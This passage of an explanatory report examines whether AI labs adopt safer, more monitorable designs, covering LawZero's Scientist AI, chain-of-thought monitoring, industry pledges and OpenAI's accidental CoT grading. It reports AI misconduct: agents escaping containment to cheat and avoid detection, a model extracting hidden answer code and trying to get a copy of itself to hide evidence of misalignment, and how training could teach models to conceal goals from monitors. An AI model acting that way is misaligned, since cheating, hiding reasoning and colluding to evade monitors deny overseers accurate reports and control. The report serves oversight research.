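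Commenters on Conjecture's post disagreed about whether cognitive emulation was worth pursuing. One wrote that a small organisation helps most by producing components others can use, while cognitive emulation would matter only if Conjecture was "extraordinarily successful". Another replied that since nobody really knows how to align AI, a proposal that is very different from the others and not obviously bad deserves credit.

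The argument was hard to settle because Conjecture withheld most of the technical details. It said other developers were racing to build the most powerful and general AI they could, and it evidently didn't want to help them. In December 2024 it published a roadmap for what it now called "cognitive software". Conjecture is not known to have released a general-purpose system built this way. Its website mostly describes automating particular workflows. The idea is most practical for that kind of work, but ordinary models also do the least harm there.

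### How Scientist AI would work

Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal professor who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, founded LawZero in June 2025. He and his colleagues had set out the lab's main idea that February in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argued that AI agents are inherently selected for self-preservation, and that powerful self-preserving agents will compete with people. In a September 2026 essay, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio pointed to recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and tried to avoid detection.

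The 2025 proposal defines agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and affordances, meaning the actions that a system is able to take. A Scientist AI would have only the intelligence. It has two main components. A world model generates theories about what causes what, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. For a question about harm, the calculation would look like this:

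P(harm | action, data) = Σₜ P(harm | action, t) × P(t | data)

Here t is a theory, and P(t | data) is the probability of that theory given the evidence. The sum includes every theory, so the system does not rely only on the most probable one.

For example, a coding agent asks to delete a folder. One theory, with a probability of 0.9, is that the folder holds temporary files, in which case the chance of harm is 0.01. The other, with a probability of 0.1, is that it holds the only copy of a company's customer records, and then the chance of harm is 0.95. The total is

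0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.104

If the company blocks any action with more than a 5 per cent chance of harm, it will block this one. A system that used only the more likely theory would have estimated the risk at 1 per cent and let the agent go ahead.

LawZero (2025) also wants to train its system differently from a chatbot, which learns to imitate human writing, including its errors and lies. The system would instead learn to understand and explain data. If a web page says that a supplement cures colds, the system should try to explain why the page says so. The supplement might work, or the page's owner might sell it. The system should judge a theory more probable if it predicts the evidence well, and less probable if it is needlessly complicated. Nobody can list every possible theory, so neural networks have to learn to approximate these probabilities.

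The reward would depend on how well the system's probabilities fit the evidence, not on what happens in the world after it answers, so training would give it no incentive to influence events.

LawZero also wants to use Scientist AI to guard other companies' agents, which would submit each action for approval as in the example. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) describes LawZero's formal safety case for a system of this kind, which is a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use. The argument can establish that safety follows from certain assumptions, but LawZero would still have to show that a real trained network meets them.

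### Objections to Scientist AI

A system that only answers questions can easily become part of an agent. Someone could ask it which command is most likely to complete a task, run the command, report the result and ask again. Bengio and his colleagues know that agency might emerge unexpectedly, and they outline ways to guard against it. These measures may prevent accidental agency, but they can't stop an owner who wants an agent from building one. Bengio looks to politics to address that. He told the news agency AFP that AI needs institutions, treaties and democratic safeguards (*'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, The Korea Times, 2026).

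Predictions can also change what they predict. If a trusted system says that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail. A system rewarded for forecasts that come true could learn to make self-fulfilling ones. Developers can avoid this incentive by training only on questions whose answers are already settled, or by asking what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. The forecast could still cause a panic, but training would not have rewarded the system for causing it.

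The guard also has to be capable enough to detect the harm in an action, so LawZero may have to keep up with the companies whose agents it wants to check. It helps that judging an action is often easier than planning it. A cautious threshold for blocking actions also helps, but it causes more false alarms. If an agent takes 10,000 harmless actions a day and the guard wrongly blocks 1 per cent of them, someone has to deal with 100 false alarms a day. A company might well respond by raising the threshold so that the guard blocks fewer actions.

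Bengio and his colleagues suggest that an AI that can't act could speed up scientific research, including research on AI safety. As a guard, it could be useful even to companies that don't intend to give up agents. This answers the complaint about Conjecture, because others can add a guard to their own systems. It also makes LawZero's plan less radical. Scientist AI is itself a design chosen for safety, but a developer who adds it as a guard hasn't changed the agent's design, and the agent is as hard to align as before.

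### What Safe Superintelligence has disclosed

SSI has not publicly disclosed its architecture or training methods. On its website, it describes how the company is run. It says that it treats safety and capabilities "in tandem", that it plans to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and that its business model protects its work from short-term commercial pressure.

In a November 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Ilya Sutskever, SSI's chief executive and formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, several times what SSI does differently. Sutskever said that SSI has "a different technical approach" and that its ideas concern generalisation, which is how a system applies what it has learned to new situations. He had a particular principle in mind but said circumstances made it hard to discuss. He suggested that AI may learn human values unreliably for the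 same reason it generalises worse than people do. If so, a solution would make a model both more capable and easier to align, so even a successful SSI model would be little evidence of which goal the company had put first.

Sutskever also thought it might be better not to build "an RL agent in the usual sense", and that capping the power of the strongest systems would help. He suggested both ideas for the whole industry, said he wasn't sure how to impose such a cap, and did not say that SSI was following either idea.

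In July 2026, NVIDIA announced an investment in SSI after getting "rare access" to its research (NVIDIA, 2026). The announcement mentions a new research direction towards "robustly aligned" AI but doesn't explain it. The investment suggests that SSI has something technically interesting, but it is poor evidence about safety because NVIDIA sells the chips that SSI will use.

A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported speculation that SSI had built a model that updates its own weights as it reads. SSI investor Gavin Baker had said a launch was days away, but none followed. If the speculation is right, the design could make oversight harder, since a model that keeps changing in use may no longer behave as it did when its developers tested it. The experts Globes cites expected such a model to be safer, but the article says it is not at all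 certain that SSI has made a safer model.

### Resources and results

LawZero started small, with US$30 million at its launch, and had more than US$35 million by August 2025 (Hemmadi, 2025, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*). Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* puts the launch funding at $40 million, probably the same sum in Canadian dollars. In February 2026, LawZero was trying to raise enough to employ more than 200 people (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*).

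In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced much more funding, a commitment of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. Some news reports treated the full amount as already received. In July, NVIDIA had donated computing resources that LawZero said would be essential for training and evaluating the core components of Scientist AI at scale. LawZero was therefore still developing those components, and it is too early to compare Scientist AI's abilities with those of a model like GPT-6 Astra.

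SSI is much richer. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) puts its total funding at about $8 billion, including $5 billion from NVIDIA, and its staff at about 50. FutureSearch found that, as of 14 November 2026, SSI had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration in the 29 months since its founding. It gave SSI an 8 per cent chance of releasing or announcing anything before the end of the year.

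By comparison, in 2025 Patel cited public estimates that OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. The total Canadian and German commitment, a little over US$200 million, would pay for about two weeks of that spending. SSI had raised $3 billion at the time, enough for about half a year.

Sutskever thought the gap in computing was smaller than it looked, because large companies spend much of theirs on serving customers and divide the rest among many projects, and because small experiments can show that a new idea works. He said that the first transformer experiments used no more than 64 chips, equal to perhaps two modern ones. Patel pointed out that the transformer became the standard design only after researchers had confirmed its value at larger and larger scales. A lab with 50 promising ideas and little computing may not be able to tell which will keep working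 at larger scales.

### Whether a safer design costs a lab its place at the frontier

Conjecture and LawZero are far behind the leading labs, but they started later and with far less money, so they would probably be behind even if they had trained ordinary language models. SSI decided to work in private and has published nothing, so nobody outside knows how good its models are. OpenAI's sparse networks are much better evidence than these labs' progress of how much extra computing a safer design can need, because OpenAI compared networks of similar ability.

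New labs have an advantage because they have no customers who depend on an older design. Anthropic had this advantage too, but it still built its products on transformers, like other labs. A lab's source of funding may matter more than its age. LawZero depends on governments and philanthropists, who can wait for results or do without a product. SSI's investors have been patient so far, although Globes reports that some are pressing Sutskever to show progress. An established company could give one of its own teams the same freedom and far more computing power.

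Bengio seems to doubt that this will happen. In an October 2026 article for the news site Transformer, he called on researchers who prioritise safety to leave the frontier companies, rejecting the common argument that a lab needs frontier models to have influence. Three organisations are too few to settle that disagreement, particularly when one keeps its design secret. Others may have tried a safer design and dropped it without saying so.

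### The five questions

Conjecture and LawZero chose their designs when they could have built on ordinary language models, as most start-ups do. They gave safety as their reason before they had a product to advertise, so their motive is as clear as Anthropic's and OpenAI's was for interpretable networks. They went further than those companies by making the design their main project. SSI has made a similar promise about its purpose, but its design is not known, so there is no choice to assess.

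It is hard to know what these labs gave up. Conjecture may have lost investors and customers by turning away from general-purpose models, and LawZero may have lost them by turning away from agents. But neither had a leading model to lose, so the choice was much easier for them than it would be for OpenAI. They also have not had to defend their designs against competitors. LawZero will face a harder test if Scientist AI works and someone offers a lot of money to turn it into an agent.

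LawZero has published its proposal, so outsiders can examine its reasoning, but they would need access to the trained system to check that it has no goals. Conjecture withheld the details others would have needed to judge whether cognitive emulation could work. The public has to rely on Sutskever's word about SSI and on the judgement of investors who have seen the research.

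## Why such choices are rare

The five questions get very different answers from case to case:

| Choice | Real alternative? | Alignability a stated reason at the time? | Something given up? | Lasted under competition? | Can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI leaves the chain of thought (CoT) ungraded | Yes | Yes, on release day | Probably little | Two years, with accidents | Very little |
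| Anthropic leaves the CoT ungraded | Yes | Partly; in full only in 2026 | Little sign of it | As a policy, with repeated leaks | No |
| Google does not penalise reasoning | Yes | Stated plainly in October 2026 | No clear sign | Too early to say | Hardly at all |
| OpenAI limits Astra's looping | Yes | Only after press reports | Unknown | One model generation | No |
| OpenAI favours process supervision (2023) | Yes | Yes | No, results improved | No | The research, not the products |
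| Google DeepMind's MONA | Yes | Yes | Some performance, in experiments | No known product | Most of the research |
| Anthropic's SoLU | Yes | Yes | Almost nothing | No known product | The research, not the products |
| OpenAI's weight-sparse networks | Not for products | Yes | A great deal, in small models only | No known product | Yes |
| Conjecture and LawZero | Yes | Yes | Hard to know | Not tested yet | LawZero's proposal, not its system |

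Safe Superintelligence is not included because it has not disclosed a design. No case gets a clear yes to all five questions. The motive is clearest for designs that no released model is known to use. For the models they sell, companies either gave up little or have not said what they gave up.

### Staying at the frontier

The leading labs believe they can influence how AI turns out only if they build some of the best models. Pachocki dates this belief at OpenAI to around 2017, when several of its research projects kept improving as they got more computing power. OpenAI then sought much more computing power than it had planned for and organised its research around "a small number of very scalable directions". He writes that the company saw no other way to be at the frontier and influence the effects of AGI. Anthropic similarly said in 2023 that it existed largely because it thought safety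 researchers needed to work on frontier models.

If a safer design makes a model less capable, the lab loses sales and, according to this belief, some of its power to make AI safer. The belief may also limit a lab's options early, since a lab that backs only what scales well is likely to drop an unusual design before anyone has spent years improving it. Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed" and sees most new algorithms as discoveries made in the course of scaling. People who think this way probably see few chances to choose a safer architecture.

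OpenAI's history gives the argument some support. Its researchers had advanced reasoning models to test, so they could show what happens when a developer penalises a model's reasoning. Anthropic and Google later adopted similar practices, and a small lab with the same idea would probably have influenced them less.

But the argument justifies rejecting a safer design only if the design would make a lab fall behind the frontier. A network that needs 100 times as much computing would do that, but 5 per cent more would not. A lab that rejects safer designs even when their drawbacks are small is building up influence without using it to make its own models safer.

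Pachocki now makes the same argument about AI that does AI research. He writes that OpenAI focuses on it because the company believes this is the only way to remain at the frontier, although he does not think that greatly speeding up such research is right for the field as a whole. His strongest reason for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI. That is also a reason to want models that people can oversee, because a defensive system with access to power grids and banks could do enormous damage if it misbehaved.

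### What labs can measure

A team that tries a new architecture soon finds out how well the model predicts text and what it costs to run, but takes much longer to find out whether the model is easier to align. For example, OpenAI gave monitoring as a reason for leaving o1-preview's chain of thought ungraded in September 2024, but did not publish a broad set of monitorability evaluations until 15 months later.

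Measures of monitorability are still indirect. When OpenAI studied how pretraining, architecture and reinforcement learning affect monitorability in November 2026, it used two proxies: how much a model can do without a chain of thought, and how well it can control what it writes there. OpenAI calls both imperfect. A model that does well on both would be able to hide its reasoning, but might never do so.

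Even a good measure of monitorability is hard to compare with money. Suppose one design cuts the cost of training by 10 per cent, and another raises the share of bad behaviour that a monitor catches from 80 to 85 per cent. The company can calculate what the first design is worth straight away, but to value the second it has to know how often the model will misbehave. If the model misbehaves 1,000 times a year, the monitor will catch 50 more cases, but if it never misbehaves, the company will gain only reassurance.

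Pachocki notes that current training methods improve easily measured abilities faster than ones that are hard to quantify. He is writing about models, but research teams that have to justify their budgets with numbers may well have the same bias.

Poor measurement is probably not the main obstacle, because better measurement has so far mostly changed what the labs report rather than what they build. OpenAI has estimated the monitorability tax without saying that it accepts that tax in its own models, and it released Astra knowing that the model was harder to monitor. In November, OpenAI concluded from its two proxies that models will become harder to monitor as it scales them up, though it cannot say how much harm this will do.

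### Paying alone

A lab that accepts the drawbacks of a safer design while its rivals don't may lose customers, staff and investors to them. Most people would then use the rivals' models, so the safer design would protect hardly anyone.

Competition explains why nobody sells a model that needs hundreds of times more computing than its rivals, but not why labs pass up benefits that take little effort. Anthropic could have checked for leaks of the CoT with a few hours' work, without losing any customers to rivals. Competition may have contributed by keeping everyone in a hurry, but a company can fix that problem by itself.

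For choices that do cost something, the outcome depends on how badly a lab needs to read its own models. Imagine two labs that must each choose between a readable architecture and an opaque one. These invented scores show how well one lab does in each case:

| | Rival stays readable | Rival goes opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Lab stays readable | 8 | 2 |
| Lab goes opaque | 9 | 5 |

The lab scores higher with the opaque design whether its rival chooses a readable design (9 against 8) or an opaque one (5 against 2). If the rival faces the same scores, both labs choose opaque designs and get 5 each, although they would have had 8 each with readable ones. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and the labs need an enforceable agreement to escape it because good intentions are not enough.

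Suppose that opacity lowers a lab's score by two more points, because its staff can no longer find faults in the model or investigate what went wrong. The scores in the bottom row fall to 7 and 3. The lab should now stay readable if its rival does, because 8 beats 7, and go opaque only if its rival does, because 3 beats 2. Both labs can therefore stay readable without any enforcement, as long as each believes that the other will.

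Some people at OpenAI think the second version is closer to reality. Micah Carroll, who works on preparing for AI that improves itself, wrote in September 2026 that monitorability would probably become a major bottleneck for responsible developers quite soon, and that nobody wants extremely capable models that can do severe harm undetected. If he is right, a false rumour that one lab has switched to opaque models could make the others follow. This would explain why Pachocki was so quick to correct the first reports about Astra.

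A lab could also limit what it loses by going first. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a plan in which one company stops its capabilities research, moves its researchers to alignment and products instead of dismissing them, and resumes if others don't follow. Irving wrote about pauses in training, but the idea also applies to architecture. A lab could promise to keep its models' depth below a stated figure for a year and to reconsider if a competitor exceeded it.

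Irving admits that a company making a conditional promise has to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its example is working, and companies don't usually act on such evidence. The problem is worse for architecture, because a company can see whether a competitor has paused its releases but not how many loops the competitor's models have.

How far a lab falls behind by choosing a safer design also depends on the pace of the field. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman are among those who agree that AI development needs to slow down. If it slowed down, a lab that needed three extra months to make a readable design work would fall less far behind. According to the article's headline, putting the agreement into practice is harder.

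### When safety and profit agree

Some choices that look like safety measures have ordinary commercial reasons. OpenAI, for instance, hid its models' chains of thought partly to prevent distillation. Even DeepSeek, which is not known for its work on safety, gave up some performance to make its model's reasoning readable.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which had learned from results alone, tended to mix languages in its reasoning. When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward for keeping to one language:

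language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the CoT

DeepSeek rewarded its model according to the share of words in its chain of thought that were in the right language, so a chain of 1,000 words with 50 in the wrong language would score 0.95. DeepSeek reported that this reward made the model perform slightly worse, but kept it because people prefer text they can read. In a test on a smaller model, maths results stayed about the same and coding results fell slightly.

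DeepSeek had an alternative, explained its decision when it published the model, and accepted a drawback. If Anthropic had done the same, many people would have taken it as a sign of concern for safety. But DeepSeek shows the chain of thought to its users, so readable reasoning makes its product better.

The comparison also raises a problem for labs that refuse to train on the CoT at all. DeepSeek's reward acts directly on the reasoning text, but it probably makes the text easier to monitor. A model can describe a plan to cheat as easily in plain English as in a mixture of English and Chinese, so under Google DeepMind's framework the reward gives it no reason to hide the plan. The reward also counteracts the drift away from readable language that sometimes occurs when developers reward only results.

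A sacrifice is therefore good evidence of a safety motive only when the lab had commercial reasons not to make it. The clearest example would be a lab that built a cheaper or more capable opaque model and declined to release it. But such a lab would have good reason to keep quiet, because every competitor would learn from an announcement that the opaque design works, so deliberate choices of this kind may be somewhat less rare than they look.

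### Disagreement inside the labs

People who care about safety also disagree about whether readable reasoning is worth much sacrifice. After the reports about Astra, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that the CoT was always going to be too fragile to serve as a backstop for long-term safety. He admired the work done to protect it and thought that work was worthwhile, but he did not want the field to adopt a principle that people must always be able to read the CoT. He thought any strategy built on that principle would eventually fail, and that attempts to make models understandable should go far beyond the CoT.

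Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company, replied that "things will break eventually" is a poor reason to break them early if they are useful and nothing can replace them yet. Achiam answered that he was making a stronger claim, that coordinating everyone around such a brittle technique was about as bad a strategy as he could imagine. Shavit disagreed that the technique was unsound and pointed to the many studies, a good number by OpenAI, that measure how far developers can rely on it.

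Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected to a cruder version of Achiam's view. He had seen people argue that the CoT no longer matters, either because interpretability will replace it or because it is already useless. Nanda called the CoT the best current tool for safety and interpretability and said losing it would be a major tragedy. He was not very worried about a model with twice as many effective layers as GPT-4, but he was worried about a gradual slide towards many loops. His opinion deserves some extra weight because he works on the methods that some people expect to replace the CoT.

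Much depends on when those methods will be ready. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon agreed with Achiam and predicted that within a year monitors based on interpretability would match or beat CoT monitors in every respect. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research did not expect strong, working interpretability that soon. He pointed out that the prediction could also come true in an unwelcome way, if the CoT became nearly useless for monitoring.

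Achiam and Shavit disagree less than their exchange suggests, since neither wanted to abandon the CoT. Shavit has the better argument about architecture. A lab can develop other tools without adding loops, so the CoT's eventual failure is no reason to make it fail sooner. But Achiam's argument does affect how much a lab should spend on keeping reasoning readable. If readable reasoning will last only another year or two whatever anyone does, a company might do better to spend the money on tools that would replace it.

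OpenAI has kept its rule against grading the chain of thought despite the disagreement, but that rule costs little to follow. The disagreement probably matters more when a readable architecture is expensive, because someone then has to persuade colleagues who doubt that the benefit will last.

### Attempts at a shared rule

If labs avoid such choices because each would bear the drawbacks alone, they could agree to make them together. The July 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues was the first prominent step toward such an agreement. Its 41 authors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence endorsed it. No author listed xAI or a Chinese developer as an employer. All 41 wrote as individuals, so the paper did not commit their companies to anything.

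They asked developers to create good tests of monitorability, to publish the results in system cards, and to take the results into account when deciding what to train and release. They gave three examples:

- A developer might consider whether to go ahead with an architecture that lacks a monitorable CoT, and explain the decision in the system card if it releases the model.
- If monitorability falls during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model.
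- A developer might accept slightly worse monitorability if process supervision made the model much better aligned.

The last example shows why the paper does not call for a firm promise. It treats it as plausible, though far from clear, that some training on the CoT could improve alignment a great deal, and an unconditional rule would prevent developers from finding out.

The labs have gone further in reporting on monitorability than in holding back from changes that reduce it. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak welcomed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun to discuss monitorability in their system cards. The EU's code of practice turns such reporting into a filing to the AI Office, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. OpenAI tested Astra's monitorability and published the unflattering result, a decline,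 but it has not publicly explained how it weighed that decline against the benefits of the new architecture.

In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief: Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommended industry norms for developers. The Forum is a trade body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023, so its advice is closer to a company position than a paper by individuals would be. One norm is "All else equal, prefer architectures that require CoTs for serial reasoning", which applies until interpretability methods can provide similar insight. The Forum also uses "all else equal" to qualify its advice against training CoTs to "look nice".

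However, all else is rarely equal. A lab considers an opaque architecture because it expects the model to be cheaper or better. Without that advantage, no lab would want the opaque design, and the advice would be unnecessary. The Forum gives a firmer example, in which a developer rejects a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its CoT much less legible. This example still doesn't cover the most likely case, in which the benefit is considerable and the loss of legibility is modest or uncertain. A lab that saved a tenth of its training compute by looping some layers twice could fairly say it had followed the brief.

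The Forum also says that other considerations may override its recommendations, and gives process supervision as an example. It has good reasons to be cautious. Nobody knows how much depth is dangerous, and a mistaken rule could lock the industry into a worse method. Competition law may also forbid competitors from agreeing on what they will and won't build. But a norm this flexible cannot give labs the reassurance about each other's actions that they need in the second version of the two-lab example.

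The news about Astra led to calls for firmer commitments from AI labs. Korbak, then at OpenAI, wrote that the day a frontier lab trained a recurrent or otherwise unmonitorable model at full scale would be one of the darkest days of the current AI era. He said this had not happened, and that he would love the labs to commit to preventing it. Carroll wanted them to agree on shared bounds for monitorability. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said it was well past time to collectively rule out the most dangerous forms of training.

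Korbak wanted a ban on certain architectures, while Carroll wanted a bound on monitorability. A ban is easy to announce but hard to define. Korbak evidently did not think that Astra looped enough to be banned, so his ban would have to specify how much looping is too much. A bound on monitorability would let developers use any design that passed the tests. But it would be only as good as those tests, and a model that could recognise them might pass without being easy to monitor in ordinary use.

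Later that month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Its four points focus on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Under deadlines agreed since, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by the end of January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

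None of these items mentions a model's chain of thought or architecture. A company could include monitorability in its roadmap, but the accord is voluntary and the published dates don't require it. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work.

*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes talks between leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a more permanent arrangement, an industry body that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who based it on the regulator of American stockbrokers. But the developer would already have chosen the architecture and paid for the training by the time the body received a model. The tests would affect the design only if developers expected an unreadable model to fail and planned for that from the start.

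No commitment by several labs to keep reasoning readable, or to limit opaque architectures, had become public by early December 2026.

### Whether a separate choice exists

Pachocki gives the labs' best defence when he writes that practical progress on alignment and monitoring has been "very intertwined with general AI progress". If so, developers would seldom face a choice between a safer design and a more capable one. One of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. It made the early AI assistants both better behaved and useful enough to sell. His other example is chain-of-thought monitoring, which became possible only when OpenAI developed reasoning models to solve harder problems.

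Both examples are sound, and there are others. OpenAI found in 2023 that rewarding each step of a model's reasoning improved results in maths, and it describes Astra as more capable and better aligned than its predecessor.

But Astra is also harder to monitor than that model, so the defence works better for alignment than for alignability. The progress that produced readable reasoning is now making it less necessary. A lab that only pursues capability will get readable reasoning while it helps performance, and will lose it when something else works better. At that point the lab does have to choose between readable reasoning and performance. Pachocki himself warns that progress in alignment may not stay far enough ahead of progress in intelligence.

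The link between safety and capability may also partly reflect the labs' own priorities. Labs give researchers and computing power to methods that make a product better as well as safer, and after a few years of that attention, these methods look like the natural way to make AI safe. Methods that help only with oversight, such as MONA, get a paper and some small experiments.

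## What outsiders can and cannot verify

To tell whether a lab chose a safer design, an outsider has to find out what the lab did, why, and what it gave up. For the most capable models, nearly all the evidence comes from the labs themselves.

Labs treat their architectures as trade secrets, and most also don't disclose how much reinforcement learning they do. When a developer publishes a model's weights and code, anyone can count the layers and calculate the opaque serial depth. Redwood Research has done this for many open models but can only guess at the closed ones. Redwood would be surprised if any closed model were more than twice as deep as the deepest open-source model that reasons in text. Outsiders still couldn't tell from published weights what a grader rewarded or which text it could read, because a finished model contains no record of its rewards.

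Outsiders can learn a lab's reasons only from its own posts, interviews and system cards. They can check when the lab first gave a reason and whether the lab later acted on it, but not whether the reason was sincere. To find out what the lab gave up, they would have to compare the model the lab released with the one it could have released, but labs rarely publish the designs they reject.

Knowing one of these things is rarely enough to establish the others. For instance, outsiders who knew how many loops GPT-6 Astra uses would still have to guess why OpenAI did not use more.

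### What OpenAI told METR about GPT-5

In the summer of 2025, METR tested GPT-5 before its release. Among other things, it searched the model's chain of thought for signs that the model was doing badly on purpose to seem less capable. Such a search is convincing only if nobody has trained the model to leave those signs out. METR could not inspect the training, so it asked OpenAI to complete what METR's *Progress Report* (2025) calls an "assurance checklist". METR wrote that the answers made it more confident that its results were not misleading.

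In the two answers that concerned the chain of thought, OpenAI said that there had been "no direct training pressure" on GPT-5 to hide or obfuscate misaligned reasoning, and that there was "no particular reason" to expect its reasoning to be less monitorable than METR would assume.

The first answer rules out less than it seems to. A company could truthfully give it after doing any of the following:

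- teaching the model to imitate examples of reasoning that staff had picked because they looked sensible
- penalising long CoTs to save computing
- grading only the answers, in a way that also changed how the model wrote its reasoning
- grading the reasoning for some other purpose, such as keeping to one language

All of these can change what a model writes down, but none directly pressures it to hide misaligned reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research made a similar point that year, writing that the examples a model imitates before reinforcement learning could have a big effect on whether it hides its reasoning, although choosing them isn't quite the same as putting optimisation pressure on the CoT. He also thought that some ways of training on the CoT might be harmless, or worth the risk. So a company has to explain how it trains on the CoT, not just say whether it does.

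Another researcher worried that outsiders could read too much into such statements. It takes a lot of work to find out whether a new training technique teaches a model to hide things, and until someone does it, the company can say it knows of no pressure to hide anything. Outsiders may conclude that the company puts no pressure on the CoT at all, when the statement may mean only that the company hasn't penalised the model for planning to cheat, which OpenAI did in its 2025 experiment.

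The second answer depends on what METR assumed, which is not public, and on how hard OpenAI had looked for a reason.

OpenAI gave the same two assurances when METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later coding model. In METR's published table, the second assurance still refers to GPT-5, presumably copied from the earlier evaluation. METR wrote that it had not independently verified the statements and had assumed they were true.

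The published assurances are also summaries. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that the public report on GPT-5 left out further details and "specific language" about the checklist, but that no redaction had affected METR's conclusions. The exact language matters when an assurance depends on a word like "direct". OpenAI could have given a more useful answer by listing what each grader could read, how it had chosen the examples the model imitated, and whether it had penalised length. But even a complete list can include only what the company knows about its own training.

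### OpenAI's accidental grading of chains of thought

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally broken its own rule by giving graders access to the chain of thought during some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models. It discovered this only after building a system to detect such errors automatically and running it on earlier training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the affected models, the faulty grader had scored 1.5 per cent of the episodes.

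OpenAI concluded that the error was unlikely to have made its models much harder to monitor. Redwood Research reviewed a draft of the disclosure and mostly agreed. OpenAI had two main lines of evidence:

1. Letting the grader read the CoT had no easily measurable effect on the scores it gave.
2. The models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant, another affected model, and found that its score was the same. It did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

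Redwood's reviewer estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 per cent of the concern that news of the error would otherwise have caused.

The other two points remain because a very small effect on the grader could still matter in a very large training run. OpenAI had compared a grader that could read the CoT with one that could not. They agreed about as often as two graders that could not read it but had slightly different instructions. If those two disagreed 3 per cent of the time, OpenAI might not have noticed a CoT that changed the score in another 1 per cent of cases. The share of all episodes with a changed score would then be

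1.5% × 1% = 0.015%

The reviewer guessed that the whole run might have contained ten trillion tokens, in which case 0.015 per cent would be 1.5 billion tokens. The reviewer thought this could be more reinforcement learning than researchers had used in almost any study of how quickly such training damages monitorability.

The reviewer then described one way the damage could happen. Suppose that in 0.1 per cent of the affected episodes, the model writes that it wants to gain power, and that the grader lowers its score only in those episodes. Over the whole run, the model might learn to stop writing such things. Its monitorability score wouldn't change, because the rest of its reasoning would be as informative as before. The share of episodes involved would be

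1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%

or about 150 million tokens of a ten-trillion-token run. (The review gives this share as 0.015 per cent, apparently through a slip in the arithmetic, so the scenario involves ten times less pressure than the review suggests.) The reviewer also assumed that the effect of a rare signal is proportional to its share of the training. That is what the simplest version of the theory predicts, but a lab's own researchers probably know much more about whether it holds in practice.

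OpenAI had some evidence against such scenarios. In several experiments, it had deliberately put pressure on chains of thought to see how much pressure was needed to change them. All but one of these experiments involved more affected samples than any of the released models, and the properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, did not change much. The reviewer found this compelling for those properties but thought a rare remark about a model's goals might disappear at a very different rate. OpenAI's staff said they thought the scenario about power was unlikely but could not share their reasons.

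A firmer answer depends mainly on knowing how much reinforcement learning OpenAI did. OpenAI left that figure out of its disclosure because it is commercially sensitive. With it, an outsider could compare the largest pressure OpenAI might have missed with the amounts that have damaged monitorability in experiments. The reviewer also suggested that OpenAI could publish a less sensitive number, how much access to the CoT changed the reward on average relative to how much the reward normally varied. That would set a tighter limit on the pressure without revealing how large the run was.

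Readers who trust OpenAI more will therefore find the disclosure more reassuring. The reviewer judged OpenAI's case under three attitudes to the missing information. If readers assume that this information would probably support OpenAI's conclusion, the case looks very reasonable. If they set aside every claim made without evidence, it looks a bit worse. If they suspect that OpenAI reported only what helped its case, it is "absolutely not convincing".

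The damage was probably small even in the bad scenarios. The reviewer put the chance that the models had learned to leave out signs of power-seeking goals, or something equally worrying, at roughly 3 per cent. Even then, the CoT would probably still reveal any harmful plans. The main loss would be early evidence of a problem with the model, and later models trained on its writing might also learn to leave out such signs. The reviewer also warned against focusing too much on accidents like this one, because training on answers and on earlier models' outputs may do more to make CoTs unreliable.

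Redwood's reviewer had no access to the training and could not assess some of the key claims in the draft, but OpenAI added answers to the most important questions before publishing. It is encouraging that an outsider got more of the facts released, though this happened only because OpenAI had asked for comments.

### What a model's behaviour can reveal

Outsiders can also look for indirect evidence in how a model behaves. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. OpenAI also told METR about internal incidents, including some in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

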